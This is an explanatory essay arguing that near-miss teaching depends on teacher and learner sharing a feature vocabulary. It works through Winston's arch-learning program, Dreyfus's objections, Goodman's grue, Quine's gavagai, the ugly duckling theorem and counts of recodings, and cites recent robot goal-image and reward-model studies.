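# Why near-miss teaching presupposes a shared feature vocabulary

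## How near-miss teaching works and what it assumes

Near-miss teaching means teaching a concept by showing the learner something that almost falls under it. A *concept* is a rule that sorts cases into *examples*, which fall under it, and *non-examples*, which do not. A *near miss* is a non-example that differs from an example in one respect, and the teacher picks it so that the learner can tell which respect matters. The term goes back to the computer scientist Patrick Winston, who in 1970 described a program that learned to recognise arches made of toy blocks. Rabold (2021), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, contrasts a tower of cubes, which is a far miss, with two touching pillars under a roof, which are a near miss. The tower differs from an arch in so many ways that a learner could not work out which of them disqualified it, whereas the pillars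 differ only in having no gap between them.

Whether two cases differ in only "one respect" depends on how the teacher or learner represents them. A *feature* is any respect in which a teacher or learner represents cases as alike or different, and a *feature vocabulary* is the whole set of features that a given teacher or learner uses. The touching pillars differ from an arch in one feature for anybody who describes blocks by what touches and supports what, but they may differ in twenty features, or in none, for a learner with a different vocabulary.

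### The mug and the coaster

Suppose someone wants a household robot to put a mug on its coaster. Instead of writing a program, they give the robot two photographs. One shows the mug on the coaster and is labeled "done". The other shows the same mug a hand's width to the side and is labeled "not done". This is *goal specification by example*, which means telling a system what to achieve by showing it states that count as success, states that do not, or both.

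The robot should reason by elimination. The table, the kitchen and the colour of the mug are the same in both photographs, so they cannot explain why the labels differ. The mug is on the coaster in only one photograph, so the robot should conclude that being on the coaster is required.

But the owner finds that difference by comparing the scenes using their own list of what is in them. Many other things changed when the mug moved. Its shadow now falls on wood instead of cork, and thousands of pixels have new values. The mug is closer to the edge of the table and lower by the thickness of the coaster. The coaster's whole face is now visible in the image, where before only its rim was. More careful photography would not remove most of these changes, because they follow from moving the mug at all.

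Robots now take instructions in roughly this form. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot model that acts on a picture of the desired outcome without retraining. It succeeded on 30.5% of attempts, averaged over 20 real-world tasks, and after further training it could also follow goals photographed from a person's own viewpoint. The model receives only the picture of success, with no near miss.

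The irrelevant detail in such pictures has been a known problem for years. *RoboCat* (2023) notes that a goal image includes features that may have nothing to do with the goal, such as lighting and the positions of irrelevant objects. Bui, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy*, compared a robot that received a goal photograph with one that received two clicked points, one on the object to push and one on its destination. With a single object on the table, the photograph-guided robot succeeded in 60% of trials and the point-guided one in 85%. With three objects, the rates were 40% and 70%. Bui and colleagues suspect that the person who staged the goal photograph sometimes moved a neighbouring object slightly by accident, and that the robot then attended to that change. With only ten to twenty trials per setting, the exact gaps mean little, but the suspected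 mechanism is consistent with the mug example.

### The argument

The case for saying that near misses presuppose a shared vocabulary runs as follows.

1. A learner gets information from a contrast only through the difference between the two cases, since whatever they share cannot explain why the labels differ.
2. The learner has no access to the difference as the teacher conceives it. It computes a difference between its own descriptions of the two cases.
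3. One difference in the teacher's description may be no difference in the learner's, or several, or one difference in something else.
4. So the intended lesson arrives only if the two descriptions agree where it matters.

Winston would probably have agreed that a near miss is near only relative to a description. In *Learning*, a lecture he gave at MIT in 2010, he introduced the near miss as something that is not an arch but "looks a whole lot like one, at least on the descriptive level". In his program, the programmer had written that description. He also talked about covenants between teacher and student. For instance, the teacher should know what the student already knows and how much the student can hold in memory. A shared way of describing blocks is more basic than either of those, and in his classroom example it was in place before the lesson began.

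The argument depends most on the third step. A toy scene is enough to prove that a single difference can become several under a new description, even when that description loses none of the information that a learner with poor eyesight would miss. The fourth step is vague, because "where it matters" could mean nearly everything or very little.

### How the lesson fails

A *missing feature* is one that the teacher uses but the learner does not represent, so cases that differ only in that feature look identical to the learner. For example, a robot might describe a photograph only by listing the objects in it. If it describes two photographs as "mug, coaster, table", but one is labeled "done" and the other "not done", it has no difference to learn from and can at best treat one of the labels as a mistake.

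Something close to this happens in real image encoders, the networks behind image search that turn a picture into a list of numbers and compare it with a similar list for a caption. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested ten encoders on pairs of photographs in which only one object moves, from the left of another object to its right. The encoders matched a caption to the correct photograph 50.2% of the time on average, which is chance. Yet a simple classifier trained on the encoders' numbers could tell left from right with 77% to 99% accuracy, so the numbers contained the information but the comparison with captions did not use it. When the researchers instead pasted two cut-out objects onto a plain background and swapped their places, the information was missing from the final list of numbers in nine of the ten encoders, although it was still present at an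 earlier stage of the network.

Whether a feature is missing depends on what we count as the learner. If the learner is the fixed comparison with captions, the distinction between left and right is missing in both experiments. If the learner can fit new weights to the encoder's numbers, labelled photographs can teach it the distinction in the first experiment but not in the second. The gap is also not universal, as *Lost in Space?* (2026) reports that simple spatial relations within one picture are largely a solved problem for modern vision-language models, which take in images and text together.

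*Entangled features* are features that the teacher can vary separately but the learner represents jointly. Suppose the robot summarises the table's layout in a few numbers, each of which depends on both the mug's position relative to the coaster and its distance from the table edge. The owner can change the distance alone by sliding the mug and coaster together towards the edge, but this changes all the robot's numbers. After learning from the two photographs, the robot may therefore give a middling score to a mug that sits squarely on a coaster near the edge, and the owner won't know why.

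A *rival feature* is a feature in the learner's vocabulary that changes along with the one the teacher meant and explains the label equally well. The visible area of the coaster is a good candidate. "The coaster must be covered" fits both photographs, and a robot that learned this rule would accept a napkin over the coaster, or a mug held in the air between the camera and the coaster. The robot may well have a clean feature for "on the coaster" too, but it has no reason to prefer it. It would help to add a photograph of the mug beside the coaster with a napkin over the coaster, labelled "not done". Together with the original near miss, this photograph forms a *single-feature contrast*, a pair of cases, labelled alike or differently, that differ in exactly one feature of a stated description. Since both cases are labelled "not done", the robot can learn that covering the coaster does not count.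 Such photographs help much less when a feature is missing or entangled, unless the robot also changes how it represents the scene.

Current robot reward models, which score a robot's behaviour against its task, have trouble with cases almost exactly like the mug beside the coaster. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, ran 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. When a robot put an object down in the wrong place, the evaluators built for robotics lowered their score in at most half of the cases. General-purpose vision-language models lowered theirs barely more often than they did at any other moment. Unlike dropping an object, which looks like a setback, a wrong placement has the same grasp, transport and release as a right one. These are rival features that accompany success in nearly all the demonstrations from which such models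 learn. More generally, Liang and colleagues say that how people construct the labels determines which differences the evaluator learns to keep.

Developers have responded by manufacturing near misses, which again raises the question of whose description makes them near. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) started from recordings of successful robots and generated 54,135 further examples, partly by cutting videos short and partly by swapping in instructions that the videos do not quite satisfy. Liang and colleagues object that a swapped instruction teaches a model to match videos to tasks, whereas an example with a wrong destination keeps the instruction and changes one relation in the scene. An instruction that is close in wording may describe a very different scene. The video may even satisfy the new instruction. *CounterAlign* (2026), which relabels demonstrations in a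 similar way, treats some of the results as possibly correct because the same stretch of movement can satisfy two different instructions.

### How much has to be shared

"Where it matters" can be read in two ways. On the *strong thesis*, teacher and learner must share the whole feature vocabulary before a near miss can teach anything. On the *weak thesis*, two conditions are enough: the relevant feature must be separable, meaning that the learner can register a change in it apart from other changes, and the learner must be able to ignore whatever else changed. Missing and entangled features violate the first condition, and rival features violate the second.

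Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) come close to the strong thesis in *Concept Alignment*, where they argue that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can attempt to align their values. The worked example in an earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane and colleagues, 2023), seems to support a weaker claim. In the example, Alice would rather buy coffee at a bakery than at a fast-food place, but the only way to the bakery is through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes for fast food. A program that assumes she knows the building is unlocked infers, confidently and wrongly, that she prefers fast food. The paper's solution is a program that considers both what Alice wants and how she pictures the city, and the 100 people who judged similar routes reasoned in much the same way. One mismatched concept was enough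 to ruin the inference, but the inference depended on that particular concept, and the program recovered by modelling Alice's picture of the city without adopting it.

There is also evidence that agreement comes in degrees. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, had machine teachers choose labelled examples for 480 people. The items were arranged on a grid that could differ between teacher and student, which varied their *representational alignment*, the degree to which two agents represent the same cases as similar and different in the same ways. A teacher who made no errors but had an alignment of 0.3 with the student produced about the same results as one who got 40% of the labels wrong and had an alignment of 0.8. Misalignment made teaching less effective but did not prevent it entirely. This evidence is indirect, because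 the examples were not near misses and the pattern was less clear for some of the category layouts, but it suggests that the requirement for shared features is not all-or-nothing.

The weak thesis still demands a lot, mostly because of the word "ignore". Engineers often train a robot's vision on recoloured and cropped copies of each image so that it learns to disregard such changes. *CIVIL* (2025) points out that this backfires when the user cares about objects of a particular colour. What a learner can safely ignore depends on what the teacher meant, which the near miss was supposed to convey.

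### Near misses without instruction

People produce near misses without being told to. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) asked each of 40 online workers to teach a friend four rules about strings of characters by writing helpful examples, and kept the data from 39. One rule was "exactly five digits", as in a US zip code, and another required square brackets at both ends. The workers chose how many examples to write and how to label them. They wrote between 1 and 13 per rule and got 6.6% of the labels wrong.

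The teachers' negative examples tended to lie just outside the rule, such as "[re7a8", which lacks only the closing bracket. Many were light edits of a positive example, such as 1234 given as a non-match after 12345 as a match. To measure this, Ouyang and Frank grouped strings that a couple of single-character edits could turn into one another. They found an average of 3.27 groups per set of examples, compared with about five expected by chance. More groups started with a positive example (102) than with a negative one (28).

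The researchers then showed each set to ten new people, who had to guess the rule. Success varied with the rule and the teacher, but a few examples were often enough. This setting is about as favourable as near-miss teaching could have, since teacher and learner both read the strings as digits, letters and brackets. Some learners still settled on a rival feature, deciding that the digits of the zip code had to be in increasing order, which 12345 and 1234 do not rule out. One teacher's set of 01234, 00000 and 58432 does rule it out, although all three are matches and none is a near miss.

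The main objection to this argument is that it treats the learner's vocabulary as fixed. A learner that sees two seemingly identical cases with different labels may learn to tell them apart, so the contrast itself can create the feature it seemed to require. Research on human perception supports this objection, and Sucholutsky and colleagues concede that their simulated students had fixed representations, while real students adapt theirs over time.

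## Winston's arch program: a vocabulary supplied by the programmer

Winston's arch program is a good test of the argument because we know what the learner could represent. The programmer supplied its basic features before the first lesson, and no contrast between examples could add to them. Winston presented the work in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), with Marvin Minsky as his adviser. Minsky and Papert explained how the program worked in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971), a summary of their laboratory's research.

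### From a drawing to a network

The program starts from a drawing of toy blocks. It looks for relations among the regions of the drawing, groups the regions into objects, and then tries to identify the objects with the help of what it has learned before. The result is a network in which each block is a node and labelled links record what the block is like and how it relates to the others. For an arch with a top block A on two posts, B and C, the links that matter most for the lesson are these:

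- B supports A
- C supports A
- A is a brick
- A is white

According to Minsky and Papert, the program could recognise contact, support and some relations of relative position from the start. It also had a small hierarchy of classes, in which bricks and wedges were both prisms and prisms were objects. It left out much of the rest of the drawing. Minsky and Papert show two arches that look quite different on paper but produce the same network, so the program had no feature for whatever distinguishes them.

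When Winston taught the same lesson in 2010, he told his students that the description left out blemishes on the blocks, and that neither height nor material seemed to matter. These omissions are sensible for a lesson on arches, but only someone who already knows roughly what an arch is could have chosen them.

Once the program has a network for a new scene, it compares that network with its current model of the concept. It uses rules of thumb to pair up the blocks that seem to correspond, then lists the differences. As Winston (1977) summarises in *Learning by Creating and Justifying Transfer Frames*, the program then ranks the differences and, if the scene is a near miss, takes the highest-ranked one as the reason the scene fails. It then changes ordinary links in the model into "must" or "must not" links. To decide later whether a new structure is an arch, it checks that all the "must"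 links are present and all the "must not" links are absent.

### The lesson

In the lecture, the first arch becomes the initial model, and five more scenes follow. Winston said that a visitor from Mars who saw only the first arch would get a general idea of what might be involved but would not know what was important.

The first is a near miss with the same three blocks but without the two support links, so the program changes "supports" to "must support" in the model. This revision rule is called *require link*.

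Next, the teacher pushes the posts together under the top and says that this is not an arch either. The new network has touch links that the model lacks, and the program adds them to the model as "must not touch", a step called *forbid link*. Minsky and Papert present the two near misses in the opposite order. In their version, the program first classifies the touching posts as an arch, because the arch it has just stored is the closest match in its memory, and the teacher then corrects it.

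The third scene is a proper arch with a red top. The model had recorded from the start that the top was white, although the lesson had not yet used this fact. A rule called *extend set* now changes the model to allow red or white. The next scene is an arch with a blue top. If red, white and blue are the only colours in the program's world, the examples now cover them all, and the program allows a top of any colour. This rule is called *drop link*, although the program keeps the link and points it at a marker that means "anything".

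Finally, the teacher puts a wedge on top and says the result is still an arch. The program moves up its hierarchy from "brick" to a class that also includes wedges, a step called *climb tree*.

Require link and forbid link *specialise* the model, so fewer structures match it. Extend set, drop link and climb tree *generalise* it, so more structures match. In this scheme, near misses always specialise the model and examples always generalise it. Winston credited the names of the rules to Ryszard Michalski, who used the same kind of rules in a program that learned to describe soybean diseases.

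The supplied vocabulary's influence is easiest to see when the program generalises. Dropping colour after three examples makes sense only because the programmer gave it a list of three colours. In Minsky and Papert's version, the program generalises to "prism" after seeing the wedge, because that is the smallest class it has that contains both wedges and bricks. If the teacher had used a pyramid instead, the smallest class would have been "object", and the program would have accepted anything on top of an arch.

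The same thing happened when the program learned "column" from six scenes. The last scene was a column of four blocks, but the model had three. The smallest class containing both three and four was "integer", so the program concluded that a column could have any number of blocks. As Minsky and Papert point out, a program that already had a concept of "small integer" could have used that instead. It would then have learned a different concept of a column from the same scenes and labels.

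### When a case differs in two ways

Suppose the teacher carelessly shows touching posts under a green top, when every arch so far has had a white one. The label "not an arch" applies to the two changes together. The teacher hasn't labelled touching posts under a white top, or separated posts under a green one. Each could be an arch or not, which leaves four possibilities: either change is enough to rule out an arch, only the contact does, only the colour does, or only the two together do.

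If two cases with opposite labels differ in *n* yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ − 2 mixtures between them that the teacher has not labelled, and 2^(2ⁿ − 2) ways to label them. There is one way for a single difference, four for two differences and 64 for three. A near miss is so informative because it leaves only one possible labelling, but the learner loses this advantage if it counts several differences where the teacher counts one.

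One way for a program to deal with a careless teacher is to learn nothing. Seifter, in *Mega-Recitation 7*, a review class for Winston's course at MIT, told students that a non-example with more than one difference is just a miss, and that the program can't change its model because any of the differences might be what disqualifies the example. This version of the program also has no memory of earlier cases, so it can't keep the miss and use it once later examples resolve the ambiguity.

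The original program ranked the differences instead. Minsky and Papert thought that, for building with blocks, support and contact ought to outrank colour, particular shapes and relations such as "in front of". With that ranking, the program would respond to the careless teacher's example by forbidding contact and placing no restriction on colour. This is the correct lesson about arches, but it came from the ranking rather than the scene. If a teacher used the same blocks to explain a colour code, the program would still learn about contact.

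The teacher and the program must therefore share the ranking in advance, as well as the features. A program with all the teacher's features could still draw the wrong conclusion if it ranked them differently. Minsky and Papert said that another kind of activity might need other priorities, "lest learning be slow or simply wrong", and that a learner would need some preparation in organising its elementary descriptions before it could learn well from examples.

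Minsky and Papert, who admired Winston's program, also made a point about children that is close to the argument about near misses. In experiments that go back to the psychologist Jean Piaget, young children judge that there are more eggs after someone spreads them out. Minsky and Papert believed that such children already have several ideas about quantity and don't know which to use when. A lesson that relies on a sharp distinction between "numerical" and "spatial" therefore assumes what it is meant to teach, since a child who could use that distinction well would not need the lesson.

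Even the near misses in the lecture contain a single difference only if differences are counted by kind. Removing the support removes two links, one for each post. Winston called this "one kind of difference with two manifestations", and he said much the same about the touch links. The two changes are of one kind because both links carry the label "support". If the programmer had used separate labels for support from the left and support from the right, the same scene would have contained two differences, and the strict rule from the review class would have excluded it.

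The number of differences between an example and the model can also change during a lesson, even if the vocabulary stays the same. Seifter used the arch rules to teach a program about table lamps. At one stage the model required an incandescent bulb, a flat base, electric power and a height between 11 and 24 inches. An otherwise matching 60-inch lamp would have differed from the model only in height. Two examples later, the model had generalised to any light source and any kind of base. A student asked whether the tall lamp would now be a near miss. Seifter said it would not, because "incandescent" is different from "light source" and "flat" is different from "base support", so the lamp now differed from the model in several ways. Whether the comparison should ignore such differences is another decision for the programmer.

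This makes the order of the lesson important. Minsky and Papert warned that a bad order could put the program, or a child, "irreparably off the track". To choose a near miss, a teacher needs to know which features the learner uses and what the learner has concluded so far.

### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the program left out the most important part of learning. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) reprints this criticism from his introduction to the 1979 edition. He says the program works only because the programmer has "told" it which features and relations to use in its descriptions. Any objects share an indefinitely large number of relations, so the first stage of learning is to pick out a limited number of relevant features and weight them, which takes repeated experience. Dreyfus concludes that because the programmer did this work, the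 program excludes the ability it is supposed to explain.

It is easy to see what he means about relations. Any two block structures are both lighter than a piano, and both nearer to the floor than to the moon. The same goes for differences: like moving the mug, pushing two posts together changes many other things, such as their distances from the door and the window. Unless something restricts the list, there is no such thing as a scene that differs from an arch in one respect. (A finite list is not enough to make the count independent of the description, either, as a simple recoding can show.)

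Dreyfus misapplies a sentence from Minsky and Papert's report to the arch program. The sentence says that the program lists all relationships shared by more than half of the candidates in a set, and Dreyfus takes this to show that Minsky and Papert assumed a finite stock of relevant features. In the report, it describes another of Winston's programs, which decides which blocks in a scene form a group. In one example, that program starts with six blocks on a table, rejects two mainly for their shape and a third mainly for its size, and keeps the other three. The mistake does little to weaken Dreyfus's objection, because the grouping program also worked from relations that somebody had given it.

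In 1971, while discussing an earlier program that solved visual analogy puzzles, Minsky and Papert considered whether a picture might have far too many plausible descriptions. They said this was not really a serious problem, and suggested that anyone who tries to write down many plausible descriptions will find it hard to get beyond simple combinations of phrases like "inside of", "left of" and "bigger than".

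That may well be true of people, and it would explain why near misses work so well between them. But an observation about how people describe pictures to each other gives no reason to expect that a learner with a different history would arrive at the same short list. The programs had the list because people wrote it down for them. The reply makes the programmer's job look easier than Dreyfus suggests, but it doesn't refute his main point.

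Dreyfus also complained that the vocabulary was wrong for arches. An everyday arch is something one can walk through, and the program had no feature for this. Winston had proposed adding one, but Dreyfus doubted that anyone could formalise a notion that depends on the bodily skill of walking. Minsky and Papert had already conceded that the program's final description, a prismatic body on two upright blocks that do not touch, did not explicitly contain the idea of a passage or hole.

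For toy blocks, at least, the gap was not as hard to fill as Dreyfus implied. Freiling (1973), in *Functions and Frames in the Learning of Structures*, proposed to represent a hole as a block of air and an arch as a hole with something on three sides of it. He did so because one of his drawings showed a single opening among so many blocks that the original program could be expected to find 15 different arches, while a program that looked for holes would find one. Freiling's ideas were tentative, and he had to pick somewhat arbitrary thresholds, such as how long a detour had to be to count as an obstruction, but they show that a better vocabulary was available. They also fit Dreyfus's first complaint, because a person again noticed that something was missing and worked out what to add. The program had been shown near misses in which the posts touched and left no passage, but it had learned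 only about contact.

I would not follow Dreyfus all the way, however.

 

His argument shows that we can't learn from the program where a vocabulary comes from, but the program still learned something. Suppose the vocabulary allows ten possible links among the blocks. The model can require, forbid or ignore each link, which makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible concepts. The program learned which of these was "arch" from a handful of well-chosen scenes, without the programmer specifying it, and that is a real achievement even if somebody else supplied the list of links.

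A handful of examples was also enough partly because the list was short. In his lecture, Winston showed a puzzle about finding what separates one set of toy trains from another. The answer is that each train in the first set has a short car with a closed top. Michalski's program could solve it with the same kind of rules as the arch program, but it received all the trains at once, with no teacher to arrange them. Because a train has so much to describe, the rules could apply in a huge number of places, and the program had to limit its search to a few promising descriptions at a time.

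### Winston's side

Winston told his students that a machine can't learn from differences between things unless it has descriptions of them. He did not deny that his own program depended on its descriptions, but he and Dreyfus disagreed about whether this was a defect.

In the 1977 memo, Winston argued that learning requires a range of competences, and that studying one of them requires turning off the others. He was defending the odd restrictions on the teacher, who may only show samples, not explain them. A program that accepted facts about arches directly would have been easy to write, he noted, but less interesting. The same reasoning can justify a fixed vocabulary. If the program had been inventing features while it learned about arches, it would have been much harder to tell what the near misses contributed.

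This is a good defence of the experiment, but a study that holds the vocabulary fixed can't show that near misses would work without a shared one. The new program in the memo has the same limitation. It learned from comparisons such as "Robbie is like a fox", where Robbie is a robot and the program had to work out which of the fox's properties the teacher had in mind. It first looked for properties that the fox had to an unusual degree, such as cleverness. If it found none, it turned to properties that its stored knowledge marked as important, and "purpose" had an importance of "very high" because a person had entered that value. Winston acknowledged that a program of this kind can't learn anything that its description format can't express. He thought this "not particularly confining", since the format covered plenty of objects and processes for research.

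In the 2010 lecture, Winston called the covenants between teacher and student *felicity conditions*. He said that for any learning to take place, one side has to know something about the other. He pictured a student's knowledge as a network with an advancing front. When a student makes a mistake far behind the front, the teacher only has to remind them of what they know, and when the mistake is far ahead of it, the teacher can tell them not to worry about it yet. The teacher should explain mistakes at the front. Students also have to trust that the teacher is giving them correct information. Near misses require a lot of this trust, because the student has to assume that the teacher chose the scene for the one difference that matters.

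Felicity conditions require less than a shared vocabulary. A teacher who knows that a student is colour-blind can avoid near misses that depend on colour without being colour-blind too. This supports the weak thesis over the strong one, since the teacher needs only an accurate idea of which differences the student can register. The arch program was not a test of how well a teacher could do this with an unfamiliar learner, because its teachers could look up exactly what it could represent.

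The program's vocabulary did grow in one way. According to Minsky and Papert, the program could use every structural concept it learned to describe later scenes. Before it learned "arch", a certain scene of nine blocks would have produced a hopelessly complex network of relations. Afterwards, the program could describe the scene in terms of arches. This could reduce many differences between scenes to one, so that a scene with one spoiled arch would differ from the original in having one arch fewer. But "arch" was shorthand for a pattern of links the program could already record, so learning it would not have supplied a relation the programmer had left out, such as contact.

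## One scene, two descriptions: why no difference is single in itself

Giving learners a finite list of features does not fully resolve Dreyfus's worry about endless relations. Two learners can each have such a list, notice everything the other notices, and still disagree about which scenes are near misses.

A scene contains two posts and a top block. The feature S is "the top rests on the posts" and G is "there is a gap between the posts". An arch has both. One learner, Gail, describes the blocks by S and G. Another, Ed, uses S and E, where E is true when S and G have the same value.

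| Scene | S | G | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | yes | yes | yes |
| Posts touching, top resting on them | yes | no | no |
| Posts apart, top on the floor | no | yes | no |
| Heap: posts touching, top on the floor | no | no | yes |

Ed has all of Gail's information, because he can work out G from his own features. There is a gap exactly when S and E have the same value. His description is a *recoding* of hers, which means that the two match one-to-one and carry the same information about the scene but divide it into different features.

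The teacher takes the top off an arch and puts it on the floor. For Gail, only S changes. For Ed, both S and E change. Pushing the posts together instead is a single change for each of them. If the teacher makes both changes, leaving a heap, Gail counts two differences from the arch and Ed counts one. In Ed's description, then, the heap is a near miss, but the arch with only its top removed is not.

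This affects what Ed learns. Suppose both learners assume that an arch is anything with certain required features, and the teacher shows them an arch and Gail's two near misses. Gail concludes that S and G are both required, since no other rule of this kind fits. Ed has two rules that fit, "S and E", which is correct, and "E" alone. If he prefers shorter rules, or learns nothing from cases with two differences, he will settle on E and call the heap an arch, without making any mistake in observation or logic. In a world this small, the teacher can fix the problem by showing him the heap and saying it is not an arch.

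E may look contrived partly because its definition started from S and G. Some staircase lights have a switch at each end and come on when the two switches are in matching positions. Someone at the bottom of the stairs can see the lower switch and the light but has to work out the position of the upper switch. The feature that corresponds to E is the obvious one for that person.

### Grue

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a riddle with the same structure. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) explains it with Goodman's invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future time, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors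 for emeralds that nobody observes before that time.

If everything is either green or blue, grue is the same recoding as E, with "observed before the time" in place of S and "green" in place of G. An object is grue when the two have the same value. Goodman called everything else "bleen".

Whether the definition of grue or green includes a date depends on which words a language starts with. Grue's does in English, but for people who grew up with grue and bleen, an object is green if it is grue and someone observes it before the time, or if it is bleen and nobody does. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), compares this to a programming language that has no multiplication, only a built-in function that computes 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A programmer could still multiply with it, but multiplication would be more complicated than the built-in function.

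The emeralds are harder than the blocks in one respect. The teacher can show Ed a heap at any time, but no near miss available today would separate green from grue, because that requires emeralds first observed after the chosen time.

### Pointing at a rabbit

W. V. Quine, another American philosopher, found a similar problem in pointing. He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't show which is meant, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and a stage of its life.

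Near misses don't settle it either, because a scene contains all of these things if it has a rabbit in it and none of them if it doesn't. Quine thought the linguist would have to ask questions like "Is this the same gavagai as that?", which takes a good command of the language. The ambiguity is harmless if the learner only has to sort scenes by whether they contain a rabbit, but not if the learner has to count the rabbits.

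Quine believed that people can learn from examples only because they already find some things more alike than others. In a passage that Churchland quotes in *How Quine Perceives Perceptual Similarity* (2020), Quine writes that otherwise any response a teacher reinforced would attach equally to every future episode. Suppose an adult rewards a child for saying "red" at something crimson and discourages the word at something yellow. If the child then says "red" at something pink but not at something orange, crimson must be closer to pink than to orange for that child. The child learned from the contrast between crimson and yellow, but applied the lesson to new colours according to which colours the child already found more alike.

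A single measure of closeness may not be enough. Quine noted that a child may treat a red ball as closer to a green ball than to a red kerchief when learning "ball", but as closer to the kerchief when learning "red".

### The ugly duckling theorem

In the 1960s, the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a theorem that makes Quine's point exact. If we add a third feature to the blocks, R, for "the top is red", there are eight possible scenes. A *predicate* is anything that is either true or false of each scene. We can specify one by writing "yes" or "no" next to each of the eight scenes, so there are 2⁸, or 256, predicates. S, G, R and E are four of them, and most of the others have no name in any language.

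The theorem is that for any two different scenes, exactly half of the 256 predicates separate them, meaning that they are true of one scene and false of the other. Each predicate is either true or false of each of the eight scenes, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to fill in the answers for the six scenes outside the pair. A predicate separates the pair if its answers for those two scenes are yes–no or no–yes, which gives 64 × 2 = 128 predicates.

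The theorem is named after the Hans Christian Andersen story because it implies that a duckling differs from a swan in as many ways as two swans differ from each other. Likewise, an arch differs from its near miss in 128 ways, and from a heap with a top of another colour in 128 ways. Goodman calculated the number of shared properties in his essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. If the universe contains n things, any two of them have exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties in common, which is 64 for the eight scenes.

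Suppose the concept could be any of the 256 predicates and the learner has no preference among them. When the teacher labels one scene an arch, 128 candidates remain. A near miss then reduces these to 64, but a far miss would do the same. For each of the six unlabelled scenes, half of the remaining predicates are true and half are false, so the learner has learned nothing about those scenes. A pair of scenes can therefore point to a feature only if the learner already favours some predicates over others.

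Goodman thought that counting only the important properties would not solve the problem, because importance shifts too easily with context. He imagined three glasses, two with clear liquid and one with red. Most people would say the two clear ones are more alike. But if one clear glass holds water, the other hydrochloric acid, and the red one water with a drop of dye, a thirsty person will group the two glasses of water together.

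He also compared similarity with motion. We can complete the statement that a thing is moving by adding what it moves in relation to. But once we add which property two similar things share, the word "similar" becomes unnecessary. Near misses have the same difficulty. A teacher could remove the ambiguity by explaining that two scenes differ only in support and that support is what matters, but a learner who understood this would no longer need to see the scenes.

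### Counting the contrasts

If teacher and learner favour the same features, near misses are an efficient way to teach. With n yes/no features there are 2ⁿ scenes, and each scene has n others that differ from it in one feature. Multiplying these counts every pair twice, so there are n·2ⁿ⁻¹ single-feature contrasts. That gives 4 for two features, 12 for three and 10,485,760 for twenty. But with twenty features, only about one pair of scenes in 52,000 is a single-feature contrast, so a teacher who chose pairs at random would almost never show one.

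The learner needs very few labelled scenes if the concept is a *conjunction*, which requires certain features to have particular values and ignores the rest. The teacher starts with one example and changes each feature in turn. If the label changes, the concept requires that feature's original value; otherwise it ignores the feature. For n features, one example and n contrasts are therefore enough, so a concept over twenty features takes 21 labelled scenes out of a possible 1,048,576.

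No teacher could guarantee success with fewer than n contrasts. After the first example, 2ⁿ conjunctions are still possible, and a yes/no label isn't guaranteed to rule out more than half of them. In a vocabulary of ten links like the one imagined for the arch program, the first arch would cut the 59,049 possible concepts to 1,024, and ten contrasts would be enough to identify the right one.

A shared vocabulary is not enough, because the learner must also be right that the concept is a conjunction. Suppose a teacher wants Gail to learn E and starts from the arch. Changing S makes the scene a non-example, and so does changing G. Gail concludes that both are required and wrongly rejects the heap, although she and the teacher use the same features.

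The numbers are much worse if the vocabularies may differ. With three features, there are 8! = 40,320 recodings, or ways to pair the eight scenes with the eight possible descriptions. Only 8 × 6 = 48 of them preserve which pairs differ in one feature. In these, the arch can take any of the eight descriptions. The three scenes one step away from it must take the three descriptions one step away from its new one, in any of six orders. Each of the next three scenes is one step from a different two of those, so it has only one possible description, and the last scene takes the one that remains. All 48 only reorder the features, swap "yes" and "no", or do both. With four features, the proportion of recodings that preserve these pairs falls to about one in 54 billion.

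These figures show that a learner can have all the information the teacher has and still share almost none of the teacher's contrasts. They don't estimate how often real vocabularies clash, because nobody builds a learner by shuffling descriptions at random.

Counting recodings also helps to separate the strong thesis, that teacher and learner must share the whole vocabulary, from the weak one. Only 48 recodings preserve all 12 contrasts, but a lesson about arches uses only the three that start from the arch. The other four scenes can take the remaining descriptions in any order, so 8 × 6 × 24 = 1,152 recodings, or one in 35, preserve those three contrasts. Under each of these, a learner that assumes a conjunction will classify all eight scenes correctly. It finds that two of its features are required and one is free, so it accepts only the arch with a red top and the arch with a top of another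 colour.

The same lesson is less reliable for a looser concept. "The top rests on the posts" is true of four scenes, and the teacher's contrasts never include one of them. The learner gets this concept entirely right in only 288 of the 1,152 recodings. So how much the teacher and learner must share depends on the concept, which fits the weak thesis better than the strong one.

### Turning the axes

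Many features vary by degree, and for these a rotation can do what E did for the blocks. Suppose the household robot's owner thinks of the mug's position along the long and short sides of the table, but the robot's camera sits at 45 degrees to them. If the owner slides the mug 1 unit along the long side, the robot records a change of about 0.71 on each of its two axes. The total distance is the same, since 0.71² + 0.71² is about 1, and the robot has lost no information, but a change in one coordinate has become a change in two.

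Unlike the change from G to E, a rotation can be slight. At 10 degrees, the same movement gives changes of 0.98 and 0.17, and a robot that ignored small changes would still treat it as a single difference. With more axes, this habit can backfire. A rotation can spread a change of 1 evenly over 100 axes, with only 0.1 on each, and the robot would then ignore the whole movement. (Whether human perception has preferred axes of its own is a question for experiments.)

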